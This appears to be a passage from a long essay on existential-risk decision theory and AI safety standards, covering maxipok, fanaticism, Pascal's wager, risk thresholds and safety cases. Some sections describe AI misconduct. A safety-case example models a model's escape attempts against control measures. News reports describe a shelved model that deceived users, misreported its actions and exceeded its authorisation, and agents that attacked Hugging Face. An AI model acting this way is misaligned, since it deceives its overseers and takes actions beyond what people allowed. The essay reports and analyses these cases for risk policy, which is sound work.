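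Bostrom later turned the idea into a rule called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (doom). He called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if the likely futures are mostly very good or very bad, with few plausible ones in between.

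### What a safer future may cost

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi think that many do lie in between. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the effect of a plan into two parts. Let *P*<sub>x</sub> be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people carry out plan *x*, and let *K*<sub>x</sub> be the average value of the future if they carry out the plan and avoid catastrophe. *P*<sub>b</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for a baseline in which people waste the time or money that the plan would have used. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the plan changes expected value by

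*P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub> = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

MacAskill and Assadi call (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> the plan's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>) its trajectory impact, because it comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

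In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future without this government has a value of 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but it is still the right choice under maxipok.

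The example depends on a low starting risk. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the same government would raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows how much worse a plan could make the future before the loss cancelled a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe now | Chance with the plan | Loss of value that cancels the gain |
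|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

People who think doom is almost certain therefore have much stronger reasons to follow maxipok than people who think it is unlikely. In Nesov's case, the plan raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, so it would be worth launching even if it led to a future only a fifth as good as the one people might reach without it. The quality of the future still matters when the chances are close. A plan with a 1% chance of a future worth 1.1 is better than one with a 1.05% chance of a future worth 1.

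### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would be a safe guide if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or about equally good, and if nothing people did could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several reasons to believe it.

Bostrom has suggested that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually find its way to the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who learns what is good and does not care, or who avoids every argument that might change his mind. A defender could say that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their money, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would eventually devote most of their resources to it. But some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as a wish to collect star systems. People may also spend without limit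 on mistaken ideals, for instance by building endless temples to their god.

Another reason is that value may have an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on a restored Earth, with no wars and very little suffering, would seem to many people close to as good as a future can be. If that is right, most civilisations that survive might come near the limit. But the limit must be far above the value of the world today, or there would be little to gain from a long future.

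Dichotomy could also hold if the best uses of matter and energy were thousands of times better than the other likely uses, because any civilisation that missed them would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. But people's sense of brightness or loudness grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too.

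Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups may divide space among themselves. If half the star systems go to people who use them in the best way, the future will have about half its possible value. A slightly different division would make the future slightly better or worse, without any catastrophe.

A reader of the paper objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than the other rules people might follow. The reader did not think the paper had shown that any other rule gives better advice than maxipok. The reader also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that miss the best futures lose more than 90% of the possible value. Such losses would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would usually give good advice. Another reader pointed out that maxipok is easier for rivals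 to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent.

This is a reasonable defence of what Bostrom wrote in 2013, but it doesn't justify applying maxipok to a plan like the world government, where the loss to the future is known and is larger than the gain in safety.

### Whether anything else lasts

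A separate defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have effects people can predict far ahead. The reasoning, as *Beyond Maxipok* explains it, is that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most other events fade over time. Yet the paper proposes good reflective governance as a further target, since institutions that let people think carefully about their future might also last.

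MacAskill and Assadi think that other arrangements could become permanent too. An AGI ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself, store backups and compare itself with them to check that its goals had not changed. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to settle them might keep them forever. A dictator could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then use an AGI to stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think something of this kind is at least as likely this century as human extinction.

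They also point out that if everything except extinction did wash out, people should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. This could make AI safety less important, because a superintelligence that killed everyone might found a lasting civilisation of its own.

### When failures are not equally bad

Maxipok does not distinguish painless extinction from a billion years of misery, since both are existential catastrophes, and the two-outcome calculation has the same fault.

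Let success have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of success, a 3% chance of an outcome with a value of −2, and a 95% chance of extinction. Its expected value is

0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × (−2) = −0.04.

If the builders hold back, there is a 0.1% chance of success and a 99.9% chance of extinction, for an expected value of 0.001. The plan is therefore worse than holding back, although it is 20 times as likely to succeed.

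The next table applies this to Nesov's 1% plan. It shows the highest chance of a terrible outcome at which the plan would still be worth launching, assuming there is no such chance without it.

| How bad the terrible outcome is | Largest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| As bad as success is good | 0.9% |
| Twice as bad | 0.45% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.09% |
| A hundred times as bad | 0.009% |

A plan with poor odds will probably fail, so it matters a great deal what failure would be like. If failed launches were worse than extinction by an average of just over 1% of the value of success, the 1% plan would no longer be worth launching. Some failures may also be better than extinction, as Tim Tyler's objection to the pass-fail view implies. A plan with only a 0.5% chance of success but a 5% chance of a tolerable future worth 0.3 has an expected value of 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.02, twice that of the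 1% plan.

This seems to support Legg's policy of applying ordinary care to whichever machine comes first, as long as that care makes failures milder. But builders can't assume that a machine with almost the right goals would do less harm than one with very wrong goals. A machine whose goals don't include people's welfare would probably kill them, while one with the goal of keeping people alive, but a mistaken standard of what is good for them, might keep them in terrible conditions. A rival's machine could do this too, so the baseline also includes some chance of an outcome worse than extinction.

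Nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, holds that there is almost certainly no limit to how bad a future could be, even if there is a limit to how good it could be. According to the full paper, if a happy Earth is close to the best possible future, and people could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, then a future that used all of them to create suffering might be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of that future could then make humanity's survival bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi use this to argue against relying on an upper limit to defend maxipok.

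One reader doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, since people with such lives could end them. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. This objection depends on the victims being free to die, which they might not be under a hostile government or a machine with the wrong goals.

### How caution can favour extinction

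People who agree on all the probabilities and values may still disagree about what to do if they treat risk differently. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) compares a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 with a charity that raises it by the same amount. Neither charity changes the relative chances of the other futures.

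In his example, a long happy future contains 10<sup>19</sup> years of excellent life and has a chance of one in 100,000. A long miserable future has a value of −10<sup>19</sup> and a chance of one in ten million. Extinction in the next century has a 1% chance, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10<sup>11</sup>. The happy future contributes 10<sup>14</sup> to expected utility and the miserable one contributes −10<sup>12</sup>, so expected utility clearly favours preventing extinction.

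A risk-averse rule gives more weight to bad outcomes. A simple version squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The one-in-100,000 chance of the happy future then counts as one in ten billion, so that future contributes only about 10<sup>9</sup>. The chance of avoiding the miserable future falls from 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup> to about 1 − 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which doubles the weight of the misery and makes its contribution about −2 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The middling future adds about 10<sup>11</sup>, too little to offset this, so under this rule the best choice is the charity that hastens extinction.

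Pettigrew argues that moral choices may have to reflect the attitudes of the people they affect, and that most populations are risk-averse. He expects many readers to reject the theory of value that leads to this conclusion, and he does not say whether they should. He also assumes the probabilities in his example. But the example shows that the cautious choice is not always the one that makes survival more likely.

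In Nesov's case, launching is still better under the same rule. Squaring the chances of success turns 1% into 0.01% and 0.1% into 0.0001%. Risk aversion of this kind can reverse the ranking only when there are at least three outcomes.

### The charge of Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Phil Goetz accused Yudkowsky of making a similar wager, in which the harm of destroying the universe outweighs every other consideration. Another commenter thought the same reasoning could have been used against the water wheel, which had some chance of eventually leading to disaster.

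Nick Tarleton answered that Pascal's wager has two faults that the case for Friendly AI lacks. Pascal had no good reason to think his God much more likely than one who saves only unbelievers. Anyone who accepted his reasoning would also have to act on any idea with a large enough promised reward.

Carl Shulman compared AI with asteroids. People can estimate the risk from a large asteroid fairly well and know how to spend money to reduce it. If the risk from AI were small enough, he wrote, they could neglect it and deal with asteroids instead. So on his view, the probability of a disaster matters as well as its size. Goetz replied that the two risks were not quite comparable, because an asteroid would not affect the rest of the universe, while a superintelligence might prevent interesting life from arising anywhere. He also wondered how anyone could then justify spending less than a tenth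 of the world's income on asteroids.

About three years later, Tim Freeman objected that Tarleton's answer did not go far enough. A hungry person with an apple would still have to work out whether Jehovah or Zeus was more likely to mind if they ate it, because any difference between infinite rewards would outweigh their hunger. Freeman proposed a limit on how good anything can be. If heaven is less than a trillion times as good as the apple, and the chance that a god cares about the apple is far below one in a trillion, the person can eat it.

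*AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* also mentions the rival gods, and adds that people reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) complained that people dismiss an argument as a Pascal's wager because the payoff is large, without checking whether the probability is small. But a claimed probability can be a distraction. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* describes someone who demands money and says there is a 50% chance that 10<sup>30</sup> people will die without it. The audience doesn't believe the 50% but pays anyway, so the number had no effect on the decision.

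This suggests testing an argument by asking whether the decision would change if the probability were a thousand times smaller. In Nesov's case it would, because a plan with a 0.001% chance of success is worse than a 0.1% baseline, so the builders should hold back. His argument is therefore not a Pascal's wager. The charge is stronger against someone who thinks the danger is tiny and still demands enormous sacrifices to prevent it.

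In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that outside lotteries, a low estimate of the chance of success almost always reflects poor evidence instead of known odds. He was objecting to the simple expected-value reasoning that a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion justifies almost $1 million worth of effort. Nesov similarly insisted that builders should know their 1%.

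### Giving up a sure thing

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the claim that any chance above zero of winning a finite prize, however small the chance, is better than any given certain benefit if the prize is large enough. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. On this theory, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize is better than a sure benefit whenever the prize is more than a billion times as good.

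Nesov's builders are not fanatics, because they have no certain benefit to give up. Both of their options will almost certainly end in doom, and launching gives them a better chance of the same good outcome. The question of fanaticism would arise if they already had a safe and good future and could gamble it on something far better.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how reasonable steps can lead to such a gamble. Someone has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They may exchange it for a ticket that offers ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that offers a hundred years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each exchange looks attractive because it makes the prize ten times longer and reduces the chance of winning by only a thousandth. But after about 4,600 exchanges the chance is down to 1%, and after 50,000 it is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so the person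 has exchanged a year of life for almost certain death.

People can respond in three ways. They can accept every exchange, which is fanaticism. They can refuse at some point, which means turning down an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. Or they can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, and so give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas found serious problems with all three.

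An upper limit on value gives a reason to refuse a gamble with a very small chance of success, since no prize can be much better than an outcome already close to the limit. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify trading a guaranteed utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But they also describe a well-known fault in such limits. The value a new benefit adds depends on how much value already exists, so the right choice today could depend on how happy people were in ancient societies or how many aliens exist.

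Hayden Wilkinson made this part of his defence of fanaticism, arguing that people who reject it may have to study ancient Egypt before they can decide what to do now. They may have to refuse the long shot until they look, even if they know they would prefer it whatever they found. Wilkinson did not find fanaticism attractive, but he thought the alternatives were worse.

An upper limit may also make little practical difference. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, anything people do changes the total only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over such a small change. MacAskill and Assadi therefore expect someone who accepts a limit to act much like someone who does not, though with more concern about losses.

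### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would treat very small chances as zero. Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. Bradley Monton has proposed a much lower threshold.

| Author | Ignore chances below about | A 1% chance exceeds this by a factor of |
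|---|---|---|
| Buffon | One in 10,000 | 100 |
| Condorcet | One in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Borel | One in a million | 10,000 |
| Monton | One in two quadrillion | 20 trillion |

Neither 1% nor the baseline of 0.1% is small in this sense. People go to a good deal of trouble to avoid much smaller risks. Cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet.

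The main problem with a threshold is that the size of a chance depends on how specifically people describe the outcome. A 1% chance of success can be divided among many specific successes that differ in small details. If there are more than 20 trillion of them and all are equally likely, each falls below Monton's threshold. Someone who ignored them one by one would conclude that success was impossible.

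Petra Kosonen has studied several versions of the proposal. One avoids this difficulty by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. But she also showed that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, and she thinks this counts heavily against the proposal.

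A threshold also causes trouble when many people act separately. Suppose 100,000 people could each lower the chance of doom by one in ten million. Under Borel's threshold, each would ignore their own contribution, although together they could lower the chance of doom by one percentage point. The 1% plan avoids this problem if one team decides whether to launch it. But a researcher or donor who adds one in ten million to humanity's chances has to decide whether to count that contribution alone or as part of a larger effort.

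### When 1% is only an example

In December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised what he called the "nontrivial probability gambit". He had argued for years against the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall sharply within a few centuries and then stay very low for perhaps a million years or more. Much of the enormous value people assign to preventing extinction depends on this hypothesis, because a civilisation that faced a high risk every century would not last long. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had replied that the hypothesis need not be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average.

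Chappell's reply relies on an average weighted by probability. Suppose preventing extinction is worth 1 on a model that is 99% likely to be right, and a million on a model that is 1% likely to be right. The average is about 10,001, nearly all of it from the unlikely model. Someone who used only the likelier model would underestimate that average by a factor of about 10,000.

Thorstad objected to the 1% figure. He wrote that anyone can invent a claim with high stakes, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and he would give that claim a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Detailed claims about the distant future compete with countless others, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true. A claim therefore needs evidence before it deserves even 1%. He also warned that the combined probability shrinks quickly when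 an argument relies on several such assumptions. Eight independent assumptions with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of one in 10<sup>16</sup>, which is below even Monton's threshold.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration, and his point was that showing a hypothesis to be unproven, or even probably false, does not show that its probability is negligible. He also denied that people who find a claim implausible may treat their own view as the default until others refute it. Another participant thought the carols were a poor comparison, because people generally want to avoid disasters and may work to keep the risk low, while nobody is working towards endless carols.

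Chappell is right that an unlikely model can determine the average, but Thorstad is also right that multiplying by a probability doesn't tell us what that probability is. To show the danger of guessing it, one reader imagined seven-year-olds choosing between three laws of gravity, in which the force depends on distance to the power of −2, −20 or −200. If 60% choose the correct −2 and the rest split evenly between the other two, a naive average gives an exponent of about −45. Even if the two wrong laws get only about 3% each, the average is about −9, which is badly wrong.

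The builders of a superintelligence could also overestimate a plan's very small chance of success. They might say 1% because no smaller number felt respectable, when the real chance is one in a billion. If the chance of survival without a launch were 0.1%, launching would give up nearly all of it.

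## Safer than the alternative and safe enough

A rule about acceptable risk could stop builders who overestimate their chances. The comparative standard, which the launch condition uses, only requires a plan to beat the baseline chance, while the absolute standard requires the plan's chance of catastrophe to stay below a fixed limit.

The table applies both standards to Nesov's plan and to a hypothetical machine in a much safer world. The absolute limit is one in a million.

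| Plan | Chance of doom without it | Chance of doom with it | Comparative standard | Absolute standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's 1% plan | 99.9% | 99% | Passes | Fails |
| A useful machine in a safe world | One in 100 million | One in 10 million | Fails | Passes |

An absolute limit that allowed Nesov's plan would have to allow a 99% chance of doom, and nobody would call that a safety limit. The second machine makes doom ten times more likely, but many people would accept it if it cured diseases. It fails the comparative standard because the only benefit that counts under that standard is a better chance of success.

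### Safe or only justified

Engineers rarely use "safe" to mean free of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Both definitions leave open what is acceptable, which could depend on the alternatives.

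Some safety equipment is dangerous to use. An ejection seat often injures the pilot's back, and a pilot uses it only because staying in the aircraft would be worse. People call the seat a safety device because of its purpose, not because ejecting is safe. In the same sense, Nesov could call his plan a safety design even with a 1% chance of success, but few buyers would accept an ejection seat that failed 99 times in 100.

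In medicine, whether a drug is safer than the alternative and whether it is safe enough are separate judgements. In the United States, a dying patient with no satisfactory treatment left can sometimes get a drug that regulators have not approved. The doctor must judge that the drug is probably no riskier for this patient than the disease. The Food and Drug Administration must also allow the treatment, and the patient must consent. Meeting these conditions doesn't make the drug safe, and the company still can't sell it to the public until it passes the ordinary trials.

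Nesov's plan resembles the unapproved drug. "Justified" describes it better than "provably safe", and changing the word doesn't weaken his argument, because he was arguing that the builders should go ahead. "Justified" would also be a fairer warning to everyone else, who would share the 99% chance of dying.

### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries set limits. Under 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once in 20 years.

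Britain's nuclear regulator treats a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Even if a reactor's core is severely damaged, the containment building may still protect people outside. In 1999 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set targets for severe core damage of about one in 10,000 a year at existing plants and one in 100,000 at new ones.

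The limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. So there is no single engineering figure that AI companies could copy.

A limit also means little unless it is clear which dangers it covers and over what period. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the old limits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a terrorist may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a yearly limit could miss the attack altogether.

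### Limits that people have proposed for AI

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could carry out a "pivotal" task. A pivotal task is one drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He was not asking for "provable" alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its builders intend) or for absolute certainty that an AI would not kill everyone.

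This is far more lenient than the proof he wanted in 2008, and he said he no longer cared what method people used. But he still wanted "justifiable cause to believe" that the AGI would leave survivors, so a hopeful guess was still not enough. He also thought that a team able to make everyone's death less than roughly certain could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. As with Nesov's key, he expected few designs to fall between near-certain failure and fairly reliable success.

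Yudkowsky's reasons for the 50% limit were comparative, although it looks absolute. He expected five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. Someone who believes that has good reason to accept 50% odds. The figure would make no sense for a company that wanted to sell a better chatbot in an otherwise safe world.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants a limit about 50 million times lower. In December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that people would accept as reasonable an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He chose this figure because he thinks the risk from AI should not exceed the background risk from asteroids and similar disasters.

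Russell's limit is strict for each individual. It allows a hundredth of the one-in-a-million yearly risk of death that many regulators accept for a single person. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so his limit still permits an average of about 80 deaths a year. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the loosest acceptable figure in the survey permits an average of 0.001 deaths a year. To hold expected deaths from AI to that level, a regulator would need an extinction limit of about one in eight trillion a year. Russell's figure is therefore less extreme than it sounds, even without counting future generations.

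His comparisons with current practice are rougher. At a conference in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Dividing estimates of 10% to 50% by one in 100 million gives this range, but those estimates are for the total risk, while his limit is for one year. If a 10% risk were spread over ten years, it would exceed the limit by a factor of about a million, which is still an enormous gap. Press reports also differ on his nuclear figure. Mint gives one in 10 million a year, while Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives one in a million. Both are much stricter than the international targets for core damage.

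Some people would allow even more risk than Yudkowsky. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how high the chance of doom must be before developing AGI becomes unacceptable. One participant answered 80%, partly because they worried about what humanity might lose by waiting.

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which requires a developer to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. In 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by either method. The companies that had published policies by then used capabilities, because these are much easier to test than risk.

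Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that figure to help choose the capability thresholds. Fixing the figure in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a motive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final number. The estimates are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

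### How a safety case works

Safety cases are common in industries where accidents can kill many people. Britain began to require them from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, a developer states a claim about a system, divides that claim into smaller ones that together would establish it, and supplies evidence for each. Reviewers then look for gaps.

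Suppose a company claims that running a new model on its own computers carries at most a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. It argues that a catastrophe would require the model to attempt an escape and the company's controls to fail. From tests of the model's behaviour, the company estimates a 5% chance that the model will make a serious attempt. From exercises in which experts attack the controls, it estimates that an attempt would succeed 2% of the time. The overall risk is then

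0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%,

which just meets the limit.

A reviewer might suspect that the experts were too weak to represent the model. If there is a 10% chance that the controls would be useless against it, an attempt succeeds with a probability of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%,

and the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, six times the limit. The company now knows which part of its argument needs better evidence. It could hire stronger attackers or cut the model off from the network.

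Formal proof can support parts of such an argument. The company might prove, for example, that its network filter blocks every address not on an approved list. It can't prove that no employee will carry the model out of the building, or that the tests of the model's behaviour were realistic, because nobody has a formal specification of employees or realistic tests. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim.

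How much evidence is adequate depends on the risk limit. Evidence that supports a risk of one in 1,000 is nowhere near enough for Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Tests cannot show failure rates that low, and the chance of a mistake in the argument would have to be similarly tiny. For a new kind of machine that its makers do not understand well, his limit would amount to a ban for now.

Russell accepts this. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called for "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI system, which he compared to a barrier across a track. Developers would first have to show that their systems have the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already do. He thought that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60.

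### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests. OpenAI had designed this successor to GPT-6 Astra to do longer tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

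The model had improved in another way, since it was less likely to give up on a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model trained to keep working despite obstacles may also act without the permission it needs.

Jain gave both a comparative and an absolute reason for the decision. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Jain also said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed requirement. Because the model fell short on both standards, the case does not show which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted. It might face that choice if a model were safer than its predecessor but still below the bar, or if a competitor were about to release a less safe model.

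The bar also concerned how the model behaved in tests, and OpenAI did not claim that the chance of a catastrophe was above some figure. It planned to find out what caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. The decision is good evidence that a company will give up a product to uphold a safety standard, at least when it can keep selling the previous model. It is weaker evidence about a launch that nobody can undo, because OpenAI could have withdrawn this model after release if things went badly.

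OpenAI also uses fixed requirements before release, when a dangerous model could already do harm. Its *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, it held back some large training runs while it set "higher bars" for the safety and security of the training environment. It restarted one on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

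### When a limit forbids the best available act

In Nesov's example, an absolute limit would leave humanity with a 0.1% chance of survival instead of 1%. The difference of 0.9 percentage points amounts to about 74 million lives on average, counting only people now alive. A regulator who enforced the limit would keep the risk from one machine low in a world where everyone was about to die from another.

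People already accept comparative reasoning about research. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Nobody asks whether the remaining risk would then be below some limit, because the mathematicians are not creating it. Someone who defends the launch of a 1% plan likewise argues that most of the danger was there before the builders. This defence is weaker because a failed launch, unlike a failed theorem, kills people who might have lived.

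An absolute limit can also reward useless systems. Yudkowsky remarked that people who only want an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. A sponge would pass Russell's test, but it would not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. Defenders of a limit can reply that the other company should have to pass the test too. This works if the limit applies to everyone and somebody can enforce it. Otherwise, the limit may stop a careful developer but not a careless one.

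### When a grim forecast permits almost anything

The comparative standard has the opposite fault of becoming easier to meet as the forecast gets worse. A plan with a 1% chance of success does not meet the standard when the baseline is 2%, but it will if the builders persuade themselves that the baseline is 0.5%, even though nobody has improved the machine. At a baseline of 0.01%, even a plan with a 0.02% chance would pass.

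The builders usually make this forecast themselves, and they may want to launch. Koessler and colleagues raise a related problem with how companies measure the risk that AI adds. If a company is allowed to include the systems it expects from competitors in the baseline, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

An absolute limit can therefore be useful even to a regulator who cares only about humanity's chances. Suppose many teams report Nesov's numbers, 1% with a launch and 0.1% without. Most are right, but some have overlooked a way to avoid disaster, and the real chance without their launch is 30%. Forbidding all the launches lowers humanity's chances by 0.9 percentage points when a team is right and raises them by 29 points when a team is wrong, so it improves the chances on average if more than 3% of the teams are wrong. Given how widely experts disagree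 about AI, an error rate of 3% in forecasts of near-certain doom would be remarkably low.

Yudkowsky might answer that pessimists like him are right much more often than that, and that the regulator's 30% is invented. Both could be true, but the regulator would still need to be very confident before trusting such a forecast.

The absolute standard also relies on estimates, and a company can understate the risk from its own machine. It has more room to distort its estimates under the comparative standard, where it can also exaggerate the danger from everything else. Outsiders can check evidence about the machine more easily than a forecast of what the rest of the world will do.

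### An exception that someone else decides

The two standards can be combined by making the fixed limit the normal rule and allowing a comparison with the alternative only in an emergency. Many industries already use two limits, a system that grew out of a 1974 British law. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An emergency rule for AI would add the exception in the last row.

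| Estimated risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Go ahead |
| Between the limits | Go ahead after reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Above the upper limit | Stop, unless an independent body finds that every alternative is worse |

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crossed a risk threshold might have to notify its board of directors or a regulator, which could then veto the decision or would have to approve it. The company might also have to run further evaluations with outside experts. A board is a doubtful judge of emergencies, since it answers to the same shareholders as the managers. A regulator would be more independent, but it would need its own estimates of the plan's chance of success and of the baseline chance. It should grant the exception for Nesov's plan only if its average estimate of the baseline chance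 is below 1%, and preferably well below, to leave room for error.

An outside decision-maker such as a government may also be able to order rivals to stop, whereas developers have to take their rivals' behaviour more or less as given. The government would then partly control the baseline chance of success. If it can raise that chance from 0.1% to 5% by halting everyone, the 1% plan is no longer the best option and there is no case for an exception. A government could also compare several developers' plans and permit only the best one, while each developer sees little beyond its own.

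The exception also has problems. If doom is the default, as Yudkowsky believes, every capable developer could claim an emergency, and the fixed limit would rarely apply. A regulator might also need months to check a claim when a rival was weeks away. Drug regulators can improve their judgement by seeing what happens to patients, but nobody could learn from a final launch that failed.

The arrangement also works only within the decision-maker's authority. A national regulator can halt the companies in its own country, but, like the developers, it has to guess what rivals abroad will do. Its government may also want its own companies to win the race, and would then share their motive for believing the grim forecast.

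## When rivals reason the same way

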